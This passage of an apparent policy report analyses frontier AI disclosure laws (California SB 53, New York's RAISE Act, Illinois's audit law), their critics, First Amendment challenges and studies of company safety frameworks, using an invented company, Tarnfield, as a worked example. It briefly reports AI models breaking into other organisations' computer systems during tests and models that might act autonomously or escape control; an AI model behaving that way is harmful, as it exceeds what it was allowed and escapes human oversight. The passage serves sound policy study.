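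*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which favours reporting, concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check its reports. But it argues that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead", partly because SB 53 also makes them publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce those risks. Employees and outside experts can compare a false report with that framework, and the ban on misleading statements adds a penalty.

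Disclosure rules deal better with lies than with poor testing. A company that runs a weak test and reports it accurately has misled nobody, and SB 53 excuses mistaken statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to face it, though damage to its reputation might cost much more.

Ziosi and colleagues write that California's approach also empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive only partly supports this. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and it or the attorney general may share them with other parts of government. The act does not authorise either of them to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general can probably use general subpoena powers, but would first need grounds for suspicion.

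Audits are the obvious remedy, and legislators have proposed them repeatedly. SB 1047 included a yearly independent audit, according to LegiPlex's summary. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act did too, but the amended version dropped it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would try again, and Illinois has since enacted the requirement. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the required ones begin.

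Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a bigger problem for auditors who must judge whether a model is safe than for those who only check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

### No minimum level of safety

An auditor could confirm that a company fully follows its framework even if the framework is bad. According to ARI, SB 53 allows a large company to say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The act also does not require a company that finds such a risk in a model already on sale to reduce it.

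ARI slightly overstates the point about empty frameworks. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a page in which a developer refuses to do any of this is not a framework. But a few weak protocols would probably meet the definition, and the act gives courts no standard for judging them too weak. The legislature seems to have known this. It wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the act imposes no duty to take such care.

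ARI wanted a federal law to follow the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had first passed it. That version prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by Cooley. It also required appropriate safeguards against such a risk, according to the bill's text on the New York State Senate's site. In December 2025 a person familiar with the negotiations told Axios that both the safety standards and the ban had been removed (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*). By March 2026, New York had replaced the version ARI preferred with a text close to the one ARI was criticising.

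Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion. It scores SB 53 on ten principles and rates three as partly met, five as vaguely met and two as absent. The low marks partly reflect the choice of principles, which include the handling of intellectual property in training data, something a law on mass casualties was not meant to cover. The "vague" rating for safety is stronger evidence that disclosure is too weak, because it rests on the law's lack of any power to prohibit a release.

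Supporters reply that companies hold most of the expertise, so a standard written now would often be wrong. They can also point out that SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties without replacing them, so people harmed by a model can still sue for negligence, and the published documents may help them win. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision, as an example of how a company's internal communications about a risk can count against it in court. Critics can fairly answer that lawsuits work best for harms that a company can pay for. A disaster that killed thousands might bankrupt the developer long before it had compensated the victims' families.

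### Slow updates and no emergency power

The complaint about updating laws applies mainly to Congress. ARI accepts that California's legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year, could probably amend SB 53 when necessary. Federal laws can take years to change even when most people agree. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which companies and models it covers, what a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report.

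The California Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, deal only with the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model". They need not cover the list of critical safety incidents, which includes the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt.

Supporters of transparency-first regulation largely agree with its critics that thresholds should be open to revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called for mechanisms to revise them and even to replace the measures behind them. The remaining dispute is over who should decide. Under SB 53, the Department should favour definitions that let a company determine whether the law will apply to a model before training it. Such planning would be harder if an agency could change the definitions at short notice. New York has nevertheless given its new office the power to write rules,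 so legislators will be able to compare the two arrangements from 2027.

The lack of an emergency power is more serious. SB 53 requires developers to warn a suitable authority of an imminent catastrophe, but does not let that authority order the company to switch off the model or cut off a customer. ARI wants federal experts to plan for such emergencies and to have the legal powers to respond.

The California Report partly answers this objection by suggesting that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal, without new AI-specific powers. Police can already seize equipment used in a crime, for example, and a governor can declare an emergency. But these powers seem unlikely to reach a model running in data centres in several other states. An order to shut a model down would also achieve little if the company had never built a way to do so, which SB 1047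 would have required but SB 53 does not. Newsom's November 2026 proposal for emergency shutdown powers suggests that he now agrees with the critics on this point.

### Evidence from the companies under scrutiny

Casper and colleagues strongly support disclosure, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also contains the critics' best argument against waiting for evidence before setting limits. They claim that the evidence on AI is biased, largely in favor of the people who produce it, so a legislature that demands a great deal of evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks.

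Part of the bias comes from money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. Casper and colleagues also cite research by Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for a big technology company or received funding from one. Birhane and colleagues found that 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics.

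Disclosed safety scores can also mislead. Ren and colleagues found that many AI safety tests mostly measured general ability, so a company could honestly report rising safety scores when its model had only become more capable.

SB 53 does little to correct this, because the developer chooses the tests, sets the danger thresholds, decides whether to involve outsiders and writes the summary. Legislators who wait for these documents to demonstrate a danger let the companies decide what evidence will exist. Casper and colleagues describe how industries used demands for more proof to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run such a campaign and later regretted it, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

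The historical comparison has limits. Casper and colleagues print unlabelled quotations from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but that does not show that the 2024 letter was wrong, because an honest sceptic with thin evidence would use much the same words as a dishonest one.

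The paper supports the narrow conclusion that a government relying on disclosure needs evidence not selected by the companies. It does not show that California should have enacted SB 1047, because it accepts that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive limits. SB 53 lacks two measures on the paper's list that would help: mandatory independent risk assessments that report their methods, and access to unredacted documents for the authorities.

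### Publication in place of change

Companies engage in transparency washing when they publish information about their practices instead of improving them. When a customer asks whether a product is safe, the company can point to its published framework, even if the framework accurately describes weak precautions. Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary disclosure can mislead because companies reveal what makes them look good. A mandate limits this by specifying which topics companies must cover, but it still lets them decide how much to do about each one. Politicians can also benefit, because passing a disclosure law lets them tell voters they have dealt with AI safety, and pressure for stronger rules may then fade.

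Policing disclosure can also draw enforcement staff away from worse conduct, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines laws on disclosing training data. The paper compares California's training-data law, AB 2013, to nutrition labelling, with "high aspirations coupled with low enforcement". The comparison fits SB 53 less well, because SB 53 makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement and sets penalties, while AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency.

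Supporters can reply that washing depends on a gap between words and conduct, which SB 53 makes unlawful by requiring companies to follow what they publish. That is a good answer for companies that break their promises, but it does not help with companies that promised very little.

The legal scholar David Pozen gives a historical reason for concern in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (Pozen, 2018). American reformers in the early twentieth century wanted publicity laws to help government restrain big business, and Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1913 of sunlight as the best of disinfectants. Half a century later, the campaigners behind the Freedom of Information Act also hoped that exposure would lead to more effective regulation. In recent decades, on Pozen's account, people have increasingly invoked transparency to reduce other forms of regulation and widen private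 choice.

Pozen takes the term "ideological drift" from another legal scholar, Jack Balkin, who uses it for an idea that comes to serve politics opposed to those it began with. The classic example is the "color-blind" Constitution, which was a radical demand for racial equality in 1896 and an argument against affirmative action by the 1990s. Such ideas drift easily because they have no inherent politics, and their effect depends on the programme they are part of. Pozen recommends judging transparency by what it achieves, as one administrative technique among others.

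Critics can argue that disclosure has displaced stricter rules in AI law too. California enacted a disclosure law after its governor vetoed binding duties, and New York removed a ban on unreasonable risk to make way for a disclosure law. Pozen was writing mainly about openness in government, so applying the argument to AI is an inference. The argument also assumes that stricter laws could have passed, but according to Stanford Law School's analysis, the political process had rejected them. If the alternative was no law at all, disclosure displaced nothing. Illinois also complicates the argument because its legislators started from California's text and added to it. The pattern would be much clearer if Congress passed a disclosure law that preempted stricter state rules.

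### Readers who cannot act

Food labels work because shoppers can act on them. A shopper who reads that a cereal is mostly sugar can buy another and benefit herself, and if enough shoppers do the same, the maker may change the recipe. Almost none of this holds for catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who reads in a system card that a model could help a novice make a pathogen can cancel her subscription, but that would not protect her from an epidemic. Most of the people at risk are not customers, and customers may even prefer the riskier model because the abilities that make it dangerous also make it useful.

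Few members of the public could judge the test results. Stanford Law School rated SB 53 as only partly meeting its transparency principle, finding that the law produces plenty of disclosure but has no means of checking that anyone understands it.

The case for disclosure can rest on readers other than shoppers. ARI itself credits SB 53 with letting the public and independent experts criticise company practices, and legislators are the most important intended readers. Large corporate customers, insurers and job applicants might respond too. But on this defence, disclosure protects people only if someone with power acts on it. For an ordinary citizen, that means persuading a legislature to pass another law.

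### A thin framework and a dangerous model

Tarnfield, an invented AI company, illustrates how far the remedies differ. It has $2 billion in annual revenue, so all the duties on large frontier developers apply to it. Its framework covers each of California's ten required topics in a single paragraph. The framework treats a model as dangerous only if the model can guide a complete novice through every stage of making a biological weapon, and it leaves release decisions to the chief executive.

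In the spring of 2028, Tarnfield's testers find that novices can complete four of six laboratory stages with the new model and one without it. The company's filters block most of the relevant requests. The testers recommend four more weeks of work on the filters, which would remove 90% of the remaining risk. The chief executive reads their memo and releases the model the following Monday, with a transparency report that accurately summarises the findings and states that no outside evaluators took part.

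Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue over a missing or non-compliant document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework. Tarnfield has published everything, told the truth and followed its framework, since four stages out of six is below its threshold. A worrying test result is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the company has nothing to report. The attorney general could argue that the framework is too thin to count as a framework, but little in the statute would support that argument.

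A tester who believes the release poses a specific and substantial danger may tell the attorney general without having to show that the company broke the law. The attorney general may then pass the warning to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but cannot use SB 53 to halt sales. The attorney general might try to do so under California's general laws on public nuisance or unfair business practices, but the result would be uncertain.

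The law has still achieved something, because journalists and legislators can read what Tarnfield did. If the company had promised in its framework to delay any model that gave novices meaningful help, the release would have been a violation, but the maximum penalty would be less than five hours of Tarnfield's revenue.

Under Illinois's audit rule, an independent auditor would examine Tarnfield's compliance within the year, probably months after the release. The auditor could read the testers' memo and would catch the company if its public summary had left out the results. Since the summary was accurate, the auditor would have to report that Tarnfield had substantially complied. The act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including how much real authority senior compliance staff have, and an outspoken auditor might mention there that the chief executive had overruled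 the testers. Tarnfield could redact sensitive passages before publishing the report, and under the Illinois General Assembly's text those redactions also apply to the copy that state officials may request.

The attorney general could sue under a ban on unreasonable risk, like the one New York dropped, even though Tarnfield had kept all its promises. The memo would be the main exhibit. A court would have to weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it, and the result might depend on a number nobody knows.

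Suppose the delay would have cost $40 million, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. If the release creates a one in 1,000 chance of an attack, the expected toll is 10 deaths, and better filters would prevent nine of them at about $4.4 million each. American regulators commonly treat $10 million or more as a reasonable price for preventing one death, so the release looks unreasonable. If the chance is one in 100,000, the filters would prevent 0.09 expected deaths, at about $444 million per death, and a court might side with Tarnfield. Expert witnesses could defend either estimate of the chance of an attack.

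The ban would probably have its main effect before any trial, because Tarnfield's lawyers would read the memo and recognize the risk of a lawsuit. New York's original act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and people harmed by the model might well cite a finding of unreasonable risk in their own suits. But if the company released the model anyway, customers would have it while the case was argued.

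Under an approval regime, Tarnfield would have to send its results to a regulator and wait. The regulator could require the four weeks of extra work without first convincing a judge. Of the four systems, only this one lets the state act before anyone has access to the model. But the regulator would face the same unknown probability as the court and might err in either direction. It would also need staff able to question Tarnfield's testers, and every developer with a harmless model would have to wait for approval too. If the regime covered only releases, Tarnfield could go on using the model internally.

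### Audits, standards or approval

Tarnfield would pass its audit, which explains why critics who share a complaint about SB 53 want different things.

Supporters of audits think the main weakness of disclosure is that nobody checks what companies disclose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. That comparison makes the Illinois scheme sound somewhat stronger than it is, because an accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write, while an Illinois auditor will check much of Tarnfield's conduct against Tarnfield's own framework.

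Critics who want substantive standards think the problem is the framework's content. ARI is one of them, although it also wants audits. It proposes letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting, draw on the best practices in companies' commitments, and set minimum safety measures.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go partly beyond disclosure. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A verifier could fail a framework as thin as Tarnfield's on that test, but Tarnfield would be too small to need one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that this top tier covers only developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on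 AI development, which is roughly five companies, and still calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart".

Advocates of requiring approval before release argue that audits and lawsuits usually come after it, and that a court cannot recall a model once thieves have copied its weights. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, run by an independent oversight body.

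The companies themselves have shown some interest in checks before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea, suggesting an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the US securities industry funds to police its brokers. Such a body would stop a case like Tarnfield's only if it could refuse a release and its members had to comply.

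## The case against mandatory disclosure

Other opponents of SB 53 think even a duty to publish is premature, costly or unlawful. Trade groups made most of these arguments in Sacramento. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis lists five groups as opposed, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, remained opposed after Newsom signed the bill, according to CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

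Developers were divided. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should only have to comply with federal standards, as *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* recounts. After the signing, OpenAI and Meta seemed to accept the law, but the White House did not. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the White House saw the bill as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI regulation.

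Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours "permissionless innovation", the general principle behind much of this opposition. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Supporters of disclosure can reply that SB 53 does not stop any experiments, and that governments need information from developers to know whether a threat is concrete and near-term.

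### Compliance costs and the patchwork of state laws

Neither side seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The committee's reprint of the joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association contains no figure. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers the state's own costs and calls some of them, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, unknown but potentially significant.

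As a rough calculation, suppose a company with $600 million in revenue assigned ten people to disclosure work at $400,000 each. It would spend $4 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of its revenue, and some of those people would be writing system cards anyway. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most duties. The burden would have to be many times larger to slow a frontier developer much.

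The letter's more specific complaints were that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, that companies had no grace period to correct mistakes (it wanted at least 60 days), and that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The act addresses the last complaint by letting developers amend a report later, and $1 million is only the maximum fine. But the act has no grace period, and a careful company might reasonably want one.

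A policy analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti reported. The group had also opposed SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue over actual harm. It told the state Senate that SB 1047 would limit competition and slow innovation (Chamber of Progress, 2024).

OpenAI warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, began as a simple-looking requirement to study the environmental effects of development, and led to long court battles that have delayed construction in the state. The comparison works better as a prediction about future laws than as a description of SB 53. Private opponents of a project can sue under CEQA, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and no review has to finish before a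 developer releases a model.

The patchwork argument has had more influence in Washington. In the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Pam Bondi quotes President Trump's complaint that state-by-state rules create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he thought was especially hard on start-ups. So far, three states have frontier safety laws, and their definitions are nearly identical. Few start-ups train models above the computing threshold, and those that do are exempt from most of the duties. A large developer could meet all three incident-reporting deadlines by following the shortest, though it would still have to register twice and, from 2028, pay for Illinois's audit.

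The worry is more persuasive about future rules, because New York's new office can write its own and later states need not copy California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has also suggested that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that bars states from unfairly burdening interstate commerce. But that doctrine applies mainly to laws that favour local businesses, and SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike.

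Some business groups would accept federal rules but not state ones. In August 2024, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) said the bill's requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, although Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require disclosure and bar state laws for three years. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he blamed the delay on lobbying, saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests" (quoted in Dougherty).

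### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump took up the patchwork argument in Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The order singles out laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. According to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026), the task force launched on 9 January 2026.

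The order does not displace any state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must agree to block the law. Companies have to comply until then.

The government's first target was Colorado's AI law, which requires developers and users of AI systems to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It is the only state law the order names, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the department relies on the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that the law compels discrimination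 by race and sex. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law since the order.

As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The equal protection argument would not work against these laws because they do not regulate discrimination, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. A suit against SB 53 would probably rest on the First Amendment, and the government may prefer to wait for rulings in cases that companies have already brought. A second group, which the Justice Department set up in November 2026, coordinates cases against people who misuse AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

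### Trade secrets and security

Publishing details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and details of its tests could help competitors. In their letter, the trade groups focused on the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services. They said that without "ironclad safeguards" these might reach criminals or foreign adversaries and make the public less safe.

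The letter supported this with a passage from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that urges caution in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But that passage is about public disclosure, and it also says that general details about risks can be made public without undermining security. The internal summaries are confidential, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. Someone could still hack the Office, but those who want stronger rules complain that the summaries contain too little for officials to judge a risk. If they are right, the summaries would be of limited use to a spy.

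SB 53 lets companies redact sensitive material from published documents if they explain why. The trade groups wanted the law not to require such material in the first place, so that companies would have nothing to explain. When a company must say that it removed a description of a security flaw, readers at least know that something is missing. The act also lets companies keep the explanation vague where a full one would reveal the secret. The redaction clause therefore answers most of the security objection, but it weakens the published evidence somewhat, because no outsider in California routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary.

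### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court applies. Strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what someone must say, requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, courts may apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, permits required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest.

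Until 2018, courts usually applied the lenient test to businesses. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other topics are controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has issued mixed rulings on this argument.

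| Required disclosure | Ninth Circuit's decision |
|---|---|
| Berkeley's warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines (2019) | Upheld the rule under the lenient test |
| Cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate (2023) | Rejected the lenient test because scientists disagreed about the risk |
| Social media companies' reports on how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content (2024) | Blocked the rule under strict scrutiny |
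| Online services' reports on risks to children and how they reduce them (2024) | Blocked the rule under strict scrutiny |
| Large companies' own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy (2026) | Declined to block the rule |
| Large companies' other indirect emissions, and their climate-related financial risks (2026) | Blocked the rules as likely unconstitutional |

The climate decision of 9 November 2026 is the most recent guide. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called it a partial victory for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups that had sued. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court blocked risk reports that would have been required of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same figure that California uses for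 large frontier developers.

On this record, SB 53's simplest requirements look fairly safe, since a model's release date and supported languages are plain facts. The framework requirement is less certain. In the social media case, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, which is close to what a framework does, but SB 53 also makes a company address ten topics whether or not it already has a policy on them. Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments seem the most vulnerable to challenge because they call for a judgment about a danger that experts dispute, and the children's law lost in court partly because it required businesses to "opine on" a risk.

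It is also unclear whether SB 53 regulates commercial speech at all. Courts look for a link between the speech and a purchase, and most people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers. California could reply that businesses choosing an AI supplier care whether its models might escape control. Both the lenient and the intermediate tests apply only if the court accepts such a link.

No developer seems to have challenged any of the three frontier laws. The closest case is xAI's suit against California's training-data law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data behind their models. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. His opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), treats the summaries as commercial speech because they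 help people compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* In a brief supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summaries to an ingredient label and urged the lenient test. Business lawyers want to confine that test. In a 2024 brief on the social media law, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that it applies only in narrow circumstances and that satisfying consumers' curiosity is not a substantial government interest. Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Supreme Court should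 reconsider *Zauderer*, as AEI noted.

xAI has not fought every disclosure law. It published a frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments on contested questions. That would make a law easier to defend, but a company's judgment of how dangerous its own model is would be among the most useful things it could disclose. Defeating disclosure rules on First Amendment grounds could also work against opponents of regulation. Rules that made companies install filters or protect model weights would govern conduct more than speech, so legislators might find these heavier rules safer in court.

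### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation in its own favor, often by backing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of pursuing capture through fear-mongering. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

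Anthropic's letter of support lends this charge some weight. It told legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed, and would create "a level playing field". The new costs would fall mainly on competitors who had published less. But the letter also repeats Anthropic's public reason for a mandate, which is that competition may otherwise lead companies to cut back on these practices. Anthropic may have both motives, and the rule may be worth having either way.

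The charge does not fit the details of the law well. Legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold fivefold, to well above the level Anthropic had suggested. This exempted smaller rivals from the law's fuller duties.

The committee's analysis shows more industry influence toward weakening the rules. To address opponents' concerns, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, eliminated the audits that would have begun in 2030, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also replaced public reports on internal use with confidential summaries. Companies that wanted weaker rules won most of these changes, which is evidence of industry influence but not of a plan to shut out start-ups.

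The criticism would be stronger if the rules became more expensive to follow. The cost of an independent audit does not shrink in proportion to a company's size, so Illinois's audit requirement will burden a developer with $600 million in revenue more than one with $60 billion.

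## What evidence the laws have produced so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there are now eleven months of practice to test the promise that disclosure would give legislators better evidence. The most informative disclosures of the year were about AI models that broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and as far as the public record shows, no statute required those disclosures. Outside researchers have learned a good deal about what companies promise from the documents that the act does require, but much less about how dangerous the models are.

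### Frameworks and release reports

Much of the public record would exist without the act. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks before any state required one, and the leading companies already issued system cards, which count as release reports under the act.

The act's own contribution is easiest to see at Anthropic, which now has two frameworks. It has published its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that the newer framework's promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows SB 53 almost verbatim. The framework's changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts them, so readers cannot check the reported changes. Anthropic is more open about the older policy and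 has published a redline, a copy that marks each deletion and insertion, with every revision since version 2.2.

Release reports are harder to judge, because nobody seems to have compared those from before and after January 2026. According to Zhu, openness improved at first and then declined on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which supplied some of the working group's evidence of an information gap. But that finding seems to describe the years before the act.

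At least one company has published more than SB 53 requires. In August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026). The act would not have required OpenAI to publish that result until it released the model.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment of the frameworks. It scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for each score. The results were posted in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline but cannot show what the act changed.

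Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would have received if it had matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
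| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that promises to hold back a model whose remaining risk is not acceptable can then decide what "acceptable" means after seeing the test results. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, with few safeguards already in place.

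The percentages are low partly because the frameworks were measured against practices that industries such as nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young field. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company keeps it. A company might also do more than it writes down. Another team could have chosen different criteria or weights, so the gap between 18 and 20 percent means very little. But the finding about vague wording does not depend on the weights. If nobody can tell from the text whether a company has kept a promise, the attorney general will struggle to prove that the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues also think it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

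The study is also an example of disclosure working as its supporters hoped, since nobody could have compared the frameworks if they had not been published. A legislature could now draft a minimum standard entirely from commitments that at least one company has already made, and the industry would find it hard to call that standard unworkable. However, companies published these frameworks voluntarily, and the frameworks describe what companies promise to do. They would help legislators draft a rule on who must sign off a release, where the best practice is fairly strong. They would be much less useful for a rule on measuring risk, where even the hypothetical best company reached only 39 percent.

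### Changes that companies do not announce

A framework is useful as evidence only if readers can tell when it changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could still be found of the same twelve developers' frameworks, 43 in all. In nine cases, a company had replaced the text at the same web address or under the same version label without adding a new identifier, so two people could have downloaded different documents with the same name.

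Only seven of the twelve companies had at least two labelled versions to compare. Anthropic had nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, moved to another document or disappeared. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, or how firmly the company bound itself. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would have learned of the change.

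Suppose a company's framework said that outside experts "will" test each new model for biological risk, and the next version says they "may". If the company writes that it has loosened its commitment to outside testing, it has announced the change. If it writes that it has updated its approach to outside testing, it has partly announced the change, because readers learn that the commitment changed but not that it became weaker. If it mentions only new cybersecurity thresholds, the change is silent.

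With M for the number of material changes, S for the silent ones and P for the partly announced ones, the study calculates two rates:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M = 64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 59 to 69;
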